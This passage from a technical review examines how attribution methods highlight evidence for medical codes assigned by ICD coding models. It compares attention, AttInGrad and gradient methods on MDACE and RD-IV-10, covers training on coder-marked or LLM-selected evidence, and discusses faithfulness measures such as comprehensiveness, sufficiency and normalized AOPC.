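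A model can also highlight a condition that often occurs with the coded one. For depressive disorder, one model highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". Counting "anxiety" as an error makes sense when measuring plausibility, but removing it from the display could hide a correlation the model had learned, which a coder might need to see when the record mentions only anxiety.

### What an F1 near 40 means

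An F1 of 40 can describe a good highlight or a poor one. Suppose the tokeniser splits "hypertension" into two tokens, the record mentions it four times, and the coder marks only the first mention:

| Highlight | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four mentions | 2/8 | 2/2 | 40 |
| Half of the marked word and two commas | 1/3 | 1/2 | 40 |

The first highlight contains only valid evidence, while the second would mostly confuse the coder. Averages over a test set combine both kinds of highlight, and nobody has measured how much of AttInGrad's lost precision comes from valid repetitions. Position-independent matching would give a rough estimate, but Edin and colleagues did not report it.

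Coders' incomplete marking of evidence explains low precision more easily than low recall. AttInGrad fails to highlight 57% of the tokens they marked. Some of these misses are harmless because it highlighted an equivalent passage elsewhere, as in about half of the misses that Beckh's group read. Others occur because it highlighted only part of a span. In the rest, it failed to find evidence that a professional coder considered sufficient.

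A perfect score also seems an unrealistic target, since the token F1 between the two annotators of Li and colleagues' RD-IV-10 was only 53.3. The second annotator marked 80% of the tokens that the first marked, but the first marked only 44% of the second's, so they differed mainly in how much text to include. The overlap between two MDACE coders could be higher or lower.

The same researchers showed how strongly such habits affect the scores. They gave Google's language model Gemini 2-Flash a discharge summary and the code I10 and asked it to pick out the supporting text. Then they repeated the test with examples from five annotated records in the prompt:

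| Prompt for I10 | Tokens selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 526 | 17.5 | 59.4 | 27.0 |
| With examples | 182 | 48.4 | 60.7 | 53.8 |

F1 doubled although the model found almost the same share of the tokens that annotators had marked. It had mainly learned to select less text, as the annotators did. An attribution method gets no annotated examples to learn from, so it can adjust to the annotators' habits only through its threshold, which has to be the same for every code.

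The highlights are therefore better for pointing a coder to a passage than for extracting complete evidence. An auditor who needs the whole supporting phrase would still have to read the text around the highlight. Even training on the coders' marked spans raises AttInGrad's average F1 only to 43.0.

### Other models and datasets

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of methods at another hospital or in another language. Edin and colleagues call for tests on other models, code systems, languages and institutions. The Spanish collection CodiEsp has enough marked evidence for such a test, at least on short texts.

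The closest replication is by Li and colleagues, who tested attention highlights on 64 of the RD-IV-10 records, which come from the same hospital. The researchers trained three models, PLM-ICD and the older CAML and LAAT, and highlighted the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights for each code:

| Model | Token F1, by position | Token F1, by text |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| LAAT | 5.0 | 7.2 |
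| PLM-ICD | 4.3 | 8.8 |

These scores are far below attention's 36.6 on MDACE, partly because so many tokens were highlighted that even a perfect ranking would have given PLM-ICD an F1 of only 13.4. In a separate test on the 50 most frequent codes, highlighting 50 tokens per code gave PLM-ICD an F1 of 9.5.

The number of highlighted tokens does not fully explain the difference in recall. Highlighting more text should raise recall, yet PLM-ICD's 200 tokens contained only 31.8% of the marked evidence. On MDACE, attention found 37.7% while highlighting about as many tokens as the coders had marked. One likely reason is that RD-IV-10's annotators marked drugs, repeated mentions and whole sentences, whereas attention may focus on a few words in each passage. Li's group also used only one seed for each model, which is a weak basis for judging a method whose results vary so much between training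 runs.

RD-IV-10 is difficult for other approaches too. Gemini 2-Flash scored highest on the same 64 records, with a token F1 of 30.1, even though its prompt named each code and asked only for the evidence. LLaMA-3.3, a language model that hospitals can run themselves, scored 27.8. A method that scores 30 on RD-IV-10 is therefore not necessarily worse than one that scores 40 on MDACE.

The unit of highlighting also affects how closely highlights match the evidence. When Douglas and colleagues highlighted whole medical entities, about 65% of the highlights matched MDACE's evidence exactly, far more than in Beckh's analysis. Their figure was also higher because they left out codes the model missed, but the result still suggests that many inexact highlights are in the right place with the wrong boundaries.

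Zhang and colleagues took another approach, training a language model with 8 billion parameters to quote the supporting text before giving each code. Of its quotations, 98.9% appeared word for word in the record, and most of the exceptions were corrected spellings or expanded abbreviations. They report that on MDACE, 74.5% of the quotations overlapped with a span marked by coders, and 54.2% had an intersection over union above 0.5.

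Because several passages can support the same code, the researchers also had GPT-5.1 match the quotations to the coders' spans by meaning, which gave an F1 of 71.9. This score is not comparable with AttInGrad's 41.5 because it counts whole pieces of evidence and accepts equivalent wording. The model that produced the quotations had also learned from marked evidence in MDACE's training records, and its quotations are generated text rather than attribution scores.

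## Training models so that their highlights match better

Training on the passages that coders marked raises the token F1 of attention highlights on MDACE by about six points. Switching from attention to AttInGrad brings nearly the same gain without any marked passages in the training loss. Newer methods replace the coders' marks with evidence that language models select, or train a language model to quote its evidence before it assigns a code.

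### Supervised attention

The usual training loss does not control where label attention falls. Cheng and colleagues added a second term that compares the attention weights with the marked evidence:

*L* = *L*<sub>code</sub> + λ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> KL(**t**<sub>*j*</sub> ‖ **a**<sub>*j*</sub>)

KL(**t**<sub>*j*</sub> ‖ **a**<sub>*j*</sub>) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t<sub>ji</sub>* log(*t<sub>ji</sub>* / *a<sub>ji</sub>*)

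Here **a**<sub>*j*</sub> contains the attention weights for code *j*, and **t**<sub>*j*</sub> is a target that puts all the weight on the marked tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets how much the second term counts.

Suppose a coder marked "hypertension", which the tokeniser splits into two tokens, so each has a target of 0.5. The model gives each token a weight of 0.2 and the following comma the other 0.6. The divergence is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Its derivative with respect to a token's relevance score is the weight minus the target, which is 0.6 for the comma and −0.3 for each token of "hypertension". Training therefore lowers the comma's score and raises the scores of the other two. The prediction then depends more on the vectors at "hypertension", which tends to make the encoder keep the relevant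 information there.

If a coder marks one mention of hypertension and leaves a second unmarked, the second has a target of zero, so training lowers its weight too. The model therefore learns the coders' habit of marking only one passage, as well as which words count as evidence.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on EffectiveCAN, a convolutional classifier with label attention. They also tried two taggers, small extra layers that predict whether each token is evidence. The linear tagger combines a token's vector with its attention weight. The convolutional tagger also uses the code's embedding and looks at nine neighbouring positions at a time. All the models learned codes from about 47,900 discharge summaries, but only 181 of these had marked evidence. The scores are averages over three training runs:

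| Method | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Token F1, by text | Exact span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, trained on codes only | 40.1 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 47.7 | 25.3 |
| Supervised attention | 40.5 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 56.8 | 27.8 |
| Linear tagger | 45.6 | 36.3 | 40.4 | 53.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional tagger | 35.5 | 51.1 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 26.2 |

Supervised attention found more of the marked evidence at the same precision. Its F1 rose by 9.1 points when matching ignored position and by 6.8 when position counted. The gain therefore cannot come entirely from learning which of several identical mentions coders prefer. The researchers suspect that the taggers did worse because they have more parameters to fit and needed more annotated records.

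Exact span F1 improved much less. In a sample of 50 pieces of evidence, the supervised model extracted 30 of the 33 single-token spans exactly but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted only "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease" and only "compartment" for "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity".

Token F1 on the validation records rose unevenly with the number of training records that had marked evidence. It was 32.0 with none, 33.2 with 121, 36.2 with 181 and 36.8 with 242. The 3.0-point jump between 121 and 181 records may partly reflect variation between training runs. A hospital that annotated only a few dozen records could expect little improvement from this method. Coding accuracy stayed about the same, with a micro-F1 between 57.7 and 58.3.

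### Reducing sensitivity to irrelevant words

Edin and colleagues tried to improve highlights without using marked evidence. They drew on research into adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too little to affect a person's judgement but enough to change a model's output. Such examples work because models depend on fragile features that people would ignore. Earlier studies found that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples also gave more plausible explanations. The researchers adapted three training methods to test whether a coding model that depended less on irrelevant words would also highlight fewer of them.

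**Input gradient regularisation** penalises large gradients. Let **X** be the embeddings of the whole record and **y** the correct codes. The loss is:

*L*<sub>code</sub>(*f*(**X**), **y**) + λ<sub>1</sub> ‖∇<sub>**X**</sub> *L*<sub>code</sub>(*f*(**X**), **y**)‖<sub>2</sub>

A model with small gradients changes its output little when a word's embedding changes slightly, so the penalty should discourage it from depending on many words at once. The gradient here is that of the loss, which combines the gradients of all the codes' logits. Apart from a constant factor, it is:

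∇<sub>**x**<sub>*i*</sub></sub> *L*<sub>code</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*p<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*) ∂*z<sub>j</sub>*/∂**x**<sub>*i*</sub>

If I10 is correct and has a probability of 0.98, its gradient is multiplied by only −0.02 in this sum. For a correct code with a probability of 0.1, the factor is −0.9. The penalty therefore acts mainly on codes that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and has little effect on the gradients behind confident, correct predictions.

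**Projected gradient descent** trains the model on adversarial examples. For each training record, the software searches for the noise **δ** that raises the loss most when added to the embeddings, with no entry of **δ** larger than ε in absolute value. It then trains on the clean and the noisy record together:

*L*<sub>code</sub>(*f*(**X**), **y**) + λ<sub>2</sub> *L*<sub>code</sub>(*f*(**X** + **δ**), **y**)

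The noise should hurt predictions most where the model relies on fragile features, so training against it should make the model rely on them less. The best settings the researchers found were ε = 0.00001 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.5. With noise this small, the loss is almost linear in **δ**, and the worst noise raises it by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so adversarial training in effect adds another penalty on the size of the gradient.

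**Token masking** teaches the model to reach the same output from a small part of the record. It starts with two copies of a trained model, a teacher *f<sub>t</sub>* whose weights stay fixed and a student *f<sub>s</sub>* that continues to learn. For each batch, the software first looks for a mask **M** that hides as much of the input as possible while changing the student's output as little as possible:

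‖**M**‖<sub>1</sub> + β ‖*f<sub>s</sub>*(**X**) − *f<sub>s</sub>*(**X**<sub>**M**</sub>)‖<sub>1</sub>

In **X**<sub>**M**</sub>, values from the baseline input of mask tokens replace the hidden ones. Despite the method's name, the mask has a separate entry for every number in every embedding, so it can hide part of a token. After rounding the entries to 0 or 1, the mask hides about 90% of the input. The software then updates the student to minimise:

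‖*f<sub>s</sub>*(**X**) − *f<sub>t</sub>*(**X**)‖<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub> ‖*f<sub>s</sub>*(**X**) − *f<sub>s</sub>*(**X**<sub>**M**</sub>)‖<sub>1</sub>

The first term keeps the student close to the teacher, which preserves coding accuracy. The second makes the student's output depend less on whatever the mask hid.

Standard training of PLM-CA took about 8 hours on one data-centre GPU. Gradient regularisation and adversarial training each took about 36 hours, while token masking added 2.5 hours of training to a model that had already finished standard training. None of the three methods reduced coding accuracy. Micro-F1 on the MDACE test records was 67.7 with standard training and 68.0 or 68.1 with each of the three methods.

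### How much the training contributes

Edin and colleagues also trained PLM-CA with Cheng and colleagues' supervised attention and compared all the versions. The table gives token F1 on MDACE, averaged over ten seeds:

| Training | Attention | AttInGrad | InputXGrad | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6 | 41.5 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 31.2 |
| Supervised attention | 42.2 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
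| Gradient regularisation | 37.7 | 41.2 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 32.2 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 41.9 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial training | 35.4 | 39.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 30.9 |

Token masking with AttInGrad, the researchers' best combination without marked evidence, scores 41.9, which they present as matching supervised attention at 42.2. It scores 5.3 points higher than standard attention. Changing the attribution method accounts for 4.9 of those points, since AttInGrad already scores 41.5 on the standard models. Changing the training adds the other 0.4, which differences between seeds could easily produce.

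The combination's advantage is clearer in the share of codes it leaves without a highlight, which is 2.8%, compared with 13.5% for supervised attention. This advantage, too, comes mostly from AttInGrad, which leaves 3.0% of codes without a highlight under standard training.

Gradient regularisation and token masking each improved InputXGrad by about 1.5 points. That is more than one would expect from variation between seeds, but InputXGrad remained far behind AttInGrad. Adversarial training helped none of the methods. It also made the attention highlights less consistent, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points between seeds, compared with 5.3 for standard training.

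It is unclear why the two successful methods helped. If they made the model depend on fewer words, the attribution scores should be concentrated on fewer tokens. Edin and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower when a few tokens have most of the total score. The entropy for InputXGrad was 0.74 with standard training, 0.74 with gradient regularisation and 0.73 with token masking. They call the test inconclusive because other changes in the scores could have raised the entropy at the same time.

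### Whether marked evidence is worth the cost

Supervised attention needs annotations from professional coders, who are expensive, and Edin and colleagues point out that each code system and version needs its own annotations. They suspect that supervision mainly makes attention a better explanation of the model and leaves the model's use of the text largely unchanged. If the model had learned to use more relevant words, every attribution method should produce better highlights. Supervision raised attention's F1 by 5.6 points, but it raised the F1 of the three gradient methods by at most 0.4.

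The gap between attention and AttInGrad also shrank from 4.9 points to 0.8. This fits the idea that attention often falls on commas and line breaks where the encoder has stored information about other words. Supervision moves attention back to the words, and AttInGrad partly corrects the same fault afterwards.

The evidence for this account is indirect, because F1 compares highlights with coders' marks and does not measure what a model uses. However, gradient regularisation and token masking raised the gradient methods' scores by up to 1.5 points. This shows that the scores can respond to changes in training, which makes their near-zero response to supervision informative.

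Beckh and colleagues view annotation more favourably. They compared a supervised model with one that used gradient regularisation. The supervised model had more exact matches with the coders' evidence, fewer empty highlights and fewer complete misses. Both models found about the same number of codes, 374 and 379 of the 586 test cases.

The supervised model's empty highlights would also rarely reach a coder, because the codes it left without a highlight had an average probability of 0.002, too low for the software to propose them. For the other model, the average was 0.10, with a wide spread. These figures come from only one model of each kind. Across ten seeds, supervision raised AttInGrad's F1 by an average of only 1.5 points. Beckh and colleagues recommend annotating evidence when a system must reproduce exact spans, and say this may be unnecessary otherwise.

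The alternative also uses some annotation, since Edin and colleagues chose the threshold for highlights using marked evidence. The threshold is a single number, so setting it probably takes far fewer annotated records than supervised attention does, but neither group tested how few would be enough.

The comparison also provides little evidence about rare codes. The MDACE inpatient charts have marked evidence for at most 918 of the 8,922 codes in MIMIC-III, so the supervised loss never directly trains the attention for the other codes. Some of the improvement may carry over to them because all codes share the encoder, but MDACE cannot be used to test this, since its test records come from the same small collection.

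### Evidence selected by a language model

A language model can mark evidence in far more records than coders can. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2-Flash select the text supporting each code in about 122,000 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They used these selections, which they call rationales, in two ways to train models that assign the 50 most frequent codes.

One model was PLM-ICD with an additional loss on its attention weights, similar to the one in supervised attention. The other treated coding as entity recognition, a task in which a model labels each token with a category. Here the categories were the codes themselves, plus one for tokens that support none of them. This tagger learned from 5,000 summaries. The researchers tested the two designs on different datasets, each against its own PLM-ICD, and measured the highlights on RD-IV-10, their collection with more complete evidence than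 MDACE:

| Model | Coding micro-F1 | Token F1 | Exact span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 73.4 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| PLM-ICD with the rationale loss | 73.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| PLM-ICD, second experiment | 68.2 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Entity tagger | 67.8 | 21.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2-Flash, second experiment | – | 29.4 | 18.2 |

The rationale loss improved highlights by only about one point. Part of the reason may be that the test always highlighted 50 tokens per code, which limits precision however good the ranking is. The tagger could highlight a different number of tokens for each code, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

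The tagger reproduced whole spans more often than Gemini, whose selections it had learned from. Li and colleagues say this is because Gemini's selections are unstable and sometimes leave out spans, while the tagger learns what evidence for a code looks like across many records. But the tagger was less accurate than PLM-ICD on rare codes. Its macro-F1, which weights the 50 codes equally, was 53.5, against 61.1 for PLM-ICD. A larger share of the codes it proposed were also wrong, with a precision of 60.9% against 67.6%.

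In a further test, the researchers trained a separate tagger for each of the five most frequent codes. For I10, the tagger's token F1 was 55.8, about twice the 27.0 of Gemini's own selections. When the researchers gave Gemini a few annotated examples before it made the training data, the tagger reached 64.9. But such examples lowered the tagger's score for type 2 diabetes from 53.2 to 49.7 and for long-term use of anticoagulants from 25.5 to 22.5. Both anticoagulant scores were below the 35.8 of Gemini's own selections.

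A model trained on evidence selected by a language model also learns the language model's mistakes. Li and colleagues had too few human annotations to compare such a model with one trained on evidence selected by humans.

### Learning codes from short spans

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to quote its evidence before each code. Annotating enough long records to cover thousands of codes would be impractical, so their method, span-centric learning, splits the training into two stages. The model first learns which short phrases support which codes, then learns to find such phrases in full records.

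The first stage uses about 200,000 spans. A larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, extracted evidence for the codes in MIMIC-IV, and the researchers kept up to ten of the most frequent spans for each code. They added terms from the official ICD-10 index and code descriptions. For codes with too few spans, the larger model wrote new ones based on the wording of related codes. It then checked whether each span sounded like a clinical record and supported its code, and replaced those that failed. Human reviewers agreed with about 97% of its final judgements.

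During the extraction, the larger model found no supporting evidence in the discharge summary for 20.6% of the code assignments in MIMIC-IV. An ordinary classifier still trains on these assignments, which may teach it to predict codes from indirect clues.

In the second stage, the model trains on only 248 full records, 181 from MDACE and 67 from the outpatient collection ACI-Bench. It learns to work through each record, writing each piece of evidence followed by its code and the code's official description. Every batch combines one full record with 15 short spans so that the model does not forget what it learned in the first stage. Without this mixing, micro-F1 on MDACE fell from 57.2 to 43.8.

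The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time and measured coding accuracy on MDACE:

| Training data | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 248 records, codes only | 36.8 |
| 248 records, evidence before each code | 43.9 |
| With extracted spans | 48.9 |
| With synthetic spans for rarer codes | 53.7 |
| With checked and replaced spans | 57.2 |

Training the model to write the evidence raised accuracy by 7.1 points with the same records. The complete method also beat PLM-ICD, which scored 54.8 after training on about 120,000 records. The gap was much larger on ACI-Bench, where the complete method scored 67.3 and PLM-ICD scored 21.0, probably because PLM-ICD had been trained almost entirely on one hospital's inpatient records.

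The short spans also raised the share of quotations that overlapped with a coder's span, from 67.1% with full records alone to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on all 120,000 records, using evidence extracted by the larger model. This version did nearly as well on MDACE, at 55.7, but scored only 53.6 on ACI-Bench and took 264 hours to train instead of 22. Marking evidence in a few hundred records can therefore help a lot if the model learns most of the codes from other material.

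### Quoted evidence and attribution scores

A language model writes quotations as part of its output, whereas an attribution score is a calculation of how a model's output depends on its input. Quotations are easier to use because they have clear boundaries, need no threshold, and software can search the record for them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the few quotations that did not match the record word for word included new errors, such as "Astha" for "Asthma", and an expansion of "vfib" to "ventricular fibrillation". If a quoted word such as "hypertension" occurs four times in the record, a search for it cannot show which mention the model selected.

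The quotation also may not be the reason for the code. When the model writes I10 after quoting "hypertension", the rest of the record is still in its input. It may have learned to quote the diagnosis, as the coders did, while the code depends mainly on "lisinopril". The quotation would then be plausible but unfaithful.

The model writes the quotation before the code, so the quotation can influence the code. Researchers could test how much by replacing "hypertension" in the model's partly written answer with an unrelated phrase and checking whether the model still writes I10. They could also leave the quotation in place and remove "lisinopril" from the record. Zhang and colleagues compared the quotations with the record and with the coders' spans, but did not report such a test. The 7.1-point gain from writing evidence suggests that the practice helps the model find codes on average, but it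 does not show that a particular quotation led to a particular code.

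## Whether the highlights show what the model used

Researchers test whether a model used the highlighted words by masking words and running the model again, because overlap with coders' evidence cannot show this. AttInGrad, whose highlights match coders' evidence best, also does better than attention on these tests, but the gradient methods do better than AttInGrad on one of the two main measures. The scores depend on the model as well as the attribution method, so they are a poor basis for comparing coding models.

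### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

If attribution scores are faithful, masking the highest-scoring tokens should sharply lower a code's probability, and masking the low-scoring ones should hardly change it. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets in which people marked the supporting text, helped make comprehensiveness and sufficiency standard measures of these effects. It calls these measures a reasonable start and leaves the question of how to measure faithfulness to further research.

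Edin and colleagues used both measures on MDACE. Let **x**<sub>−*k*</sub> be the record with its *k* highest-scoring tokens masked, and **x**<sub>+*k*</sub> the record with everything except those *k* tokens masked. For code *j*:

Comprehensiveness = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*=0…*K*</sub> max(0, *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**) − *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**<sub>−*k*</sub>)) / *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**)

Sufficiency = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*=0…*K*</sub> max(0, *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**) − *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**<sub>+*k*</sub>)) / *p<sub>j</sub>*(**x**)

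Each term is the fraction of the probability lost through masking, with any rise counted as zero. Higher comprehensiveness is better. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it measures how much probability is lost when the model receives only the top tokens. A method with low comprehensiveness gives high scores to tokens that hardly affect the prediction, while one with high sufficiency gives low scores to tokens the prediction depends on.

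The researchers set *K* to 100. When they included every token, comprehensiveness came close to 1 and sufficiency close to 0, which made the methods hard to tell apart.

The toy model from the earlier sections, in which either of two mentions of hypertension is enough for I10 and a drug adds a little, shows how the measures work. With *K* = 3, two possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
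|---|---|---|
| Both mentions, then the drug | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| The drug, then both mentions | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Occlusion ranks the drug first because it masks one token at a time. Comprehensiveness gives the other ranking a higher score because its second step masks both mentions together.

### Results on MDACE

The table gives averages over ten PLM-CA models with standard training, with standard deviations across seeds:

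| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |
| Attention | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| InputXGrad | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| Rollout | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
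| Random scores | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |

If a prediction kept its full probability until one particular token was masked and then dropped to zero, a comprehensiveness of 0.86 would mean that the drop came at about the 15th masked token, and 0.75 at about the 26th. A sufficiency of 0.17 would mean that the model needed the top 17 tokens to keep its prediction, and 0.29 the top 29.

AttInGrad is best at finding tokens whose removal damages the prediction (comprehensiveness), but InputXGrad needs fewer tokens to preserve it (sufficiency). AttInGrad's lead over InputXGrad on comprehensiveness is large compared with the variation between seeds. Its lead over attention is only half of attention's standard deviation, and it trails InputXGrad on sufficiency by about one standard deviation.

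Attention has weaker sufficiency, possibly because it often falls on commas and line breaks that hold information about other words. If it ranks the comma after "hypertension" high and the word itself low, the test keeps the comma and masks the word, so the encoder has no diagnosis to store at the comma when it runs again. InputXGrad is more likely to keep the word, and AttInGrad falls between the two.

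Both measures mostly concern tokens that a coder would never see highlighted. The coders marked between three and four tokens per code on average, and AttInGrad's threshold selects about as many, but the tests cover the 100 top-ranked tokens. A method could rank the first few tokens badly and still score well if it placed the important ones among the next 20.

### Masked records as inputs

The probability may drop because masking removed evidence or because the masked record looks unusual to the model. The second cause is a much greater risk for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness masks at most 100 tokens, about 4% of a median discharge summary in MIMIC-III, while sufficiency leaves at most 100 tokens unmasked. The model then reads a few scattered words among thousands of mask tokens, which is unlike anything in its training records.

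This problem affects all methods applied to the same model, but perhaps not equally. One method may keep whole phrases and another isolated punctuation, and the model may handle the phrases better for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) review this criticism and another, that masking tests are themselves a kind of attribution method. For instance, the first step of comprehensiveness is the occlusion score of the top token divided by the original probability. A high result could then mean only that a method resembles masking. An independent record of what the model used could settle the matter, but none exists for coding models, as it did for the film reviews with artificial tokens.

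### Scores that depend on the model

The highest and lowest possible scores also differ between models. Suppose a second toy model doesn't use the second mention of hypertension, so its logit is *z* = −3 + 6*a* + *d*. On the full record it gives I10 the same probability as the first model. Its best possible ranking is the first mention, then the drug, then the unused mention, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.93. The first model cannot score above 0.61, whatever the ranking, because masking only one of the mentions doesn't change its output.

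An attribution method could wrongly rank the ignored mention first for the second model, followed by the other mention and the drug. This ranking would have a comprehensiveness of 0.61, the same as a perfect ranking for the first model.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues correct for this by rescaling. They call the average drop in output over a sequence of masked inputs the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and treat comprehensiveness and sufficiency as two versions of it. Normalized AOPC places a score *A* between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach on the same model and input:

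*A*<sub>norm</sub> = (*A* − *A*<sub>low</sub>) / (*A*<sub>high</sub> − *A*<sub>low</sub>)

| | Either mention is enough | Only the first mention counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible comprehensiveness | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Highest possible comprehensiveness | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Comprehensiveness of the ranking | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Normalized | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The scores are also worse when a model relies on more words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues compare two linear models with four inputs each, where each input's exact contribution is known. Ranking the inputs by those contributions gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 for the model that depends mostly on one input and 0.75 for the model that spreads its weight more evenly.

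They then tested twelve language models on reviews, news and sentence pairs. On short reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalizing often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of the attribution methods within a model. On the news dataset, the rank correlation between raw and normalized comprehensiveness was 0.25 when they compared models and 0.90 when they compared methods.

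Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the tokens, which is feasible only for texts of up to about a dozen words. For longer texts, the researchers use beam search, which masks one token at a time and keeps only the *B* best orders so far. This takes about *BN*² model runs for *N* tokens. With *B* = 5, a 512-token text took around ten minutes on a data-centre GPU. A discharge summary of median length would need about 29 million runs for each code, or roughly 2.4 million if the search stopped after 100 tokens.

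Normalizing mattered less on longer texts. The researchers suggest this is because most tokens in a long text have no effect, and averaging over them pushes every score towards the same value. Normalizing may still matter in medical coding, since stopping at 100 tokens leaves most of these tokens out of the average.

### Comparing coding models trained in different ways

The order of the methods in the MDACE results is probably safe, because every method explained the same ten models. Comparisons between training methods are less secure. For each kind of training, the average sufficiency was:

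| Training | Attention | AttInGrad | InputXGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Supervised attention | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Token masking | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Supervised attention has the worst sufficiency, but this may reflect a change in the models rather than less faithful attention. Supervision acts directly only on the attention weights, yet sufficiency rose by about half for all three methods. The supervised models might need more of the record to make a prediction or might handle nearly empty records worse. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. InputXGrad, for example, scored between 0.75 and 0.77 under every kind of training.

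Edin and colleagues treat the difference in sufficiency as evidence for their own combination, token masking with AttInGrad, which scored 0.18 against 0.42 for supervised attention. Yet in the same paper they criticise two earlier studies for using AOPC to compare models. Only normalized scores could show how much of the difference comes from the explanations, and nobody appears to have published them for medical coding.

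Comparing attention with InputXGrad within the supervised models avoids this problem. Training on coders' evidence made attention the more plausible of the two by ten points of F1, but its sufficiency is still worse, at 0.42 compared with InputXGrad's 0.26.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues report that even models that differ only in random seed have different limits. This probably had little effect on comprehensiveness under standard training, where InputXGrad's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its sufficiency scores under supervised attention had a standard deviation of 0.09.

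The same caution applies to a test by Li and colleagues, who compared PLM-ICD with the older CAML and LAAT. They removed the most-attended tokens, or kept only those, and measured how many of each model's most probable codes were still correct. Given only the 200 most-attended tokens (11 to 16% of the text), PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most frequent codes and 25% on the full code lists. The most-attended tokens therefore contain much, but not all, of the information PLM-ICD uses.

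When the researchers removed the most-attended tokens instead, PLM-ICD lost less precision than LAAT, and on MIMIC-III it also lost less than CAML. They suggest that pretraining helps PLM-ICD extract information from the remaining text. If so, removing the top tokens from even a perfect ranking would reduce PLM-ICD's precision less, so its smaller drop does not show that its attention is less faithful.

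### Removing the most attended passage

Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, applied a simpler test to a new classifier. Their model improves the coding of rare codes by adding synonyms and abbreviations for each code and by learning which codes tend to occur together. For each code, they removed the five-token window with the most attention and measured how far the code's probability fell. As a control, they removed a random window of the same length:

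| Model | Most attended window | Random window | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLa-ICD, all codes | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.074 |
| CoLa-ICD, rare codes | 0.113 | 0.037 | 0.076 |
| Without the added terms, all codes | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Without the links between codes, all codes | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

Removing the most attended window has about four times the effect of removing a random one, and the difference is statistically significant. Attention in this model is therefore related to what the model uses. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman describe the effect as stronger for rare codes, but removing a random window also has a larger effect for those codes, so the difference between the two is nearly the same.

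A random window is an easy control to beat, because most of a discharge summary is irrelevant to any one code. On MDACE, rollout had a comprehensiveness of 0.39 against 0.03 for random scores, although fewer than 2% of the tokens it highlighted were evidence. A harder test would remove every five-token window in turn and check where the most attended one ranks. That would take a few thousand runs per record, with each run giving results for all codes. The researchers also did not compare attention with a gradient method.

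The average drop of 0.097 is also hard to interpret. Removing one window cannot show whether the record repeats the evidence elsewhere, the model combines many weak clues, or attention missed the most important passage.

Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman conclude from the smaller differences in the reduced models that the added components help attention select more useful text. But the differences may be smaller because the reduced models' predictions depend on text spread over more of the record. Removing any single window would then have less effect, even if attention had selected the most useful one.

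### The case against aiming for plausibility

Better agreement with human evidence does not guarantee better results on masking tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that even passages marked by people do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A model's prediction may not depend on the words that people consider decisive, or may depend on others as well. A developer who improves one kind of score can make the other worse.

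Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize faithfulness, and they are most concerned about cases where the model is wrong. In the earlier example, a patient with normal blood pressure takes lisinopril for heart failure. If the record also mentions that the patient's mother has hypertension, a faithful highlight would show the drug's name and let the coder reject I10. A method designed to select words like those coders mark might instead show "hypertension" from the family history. A coder who reads only that word could accept the wrong code, and the error would enter the patient's record.

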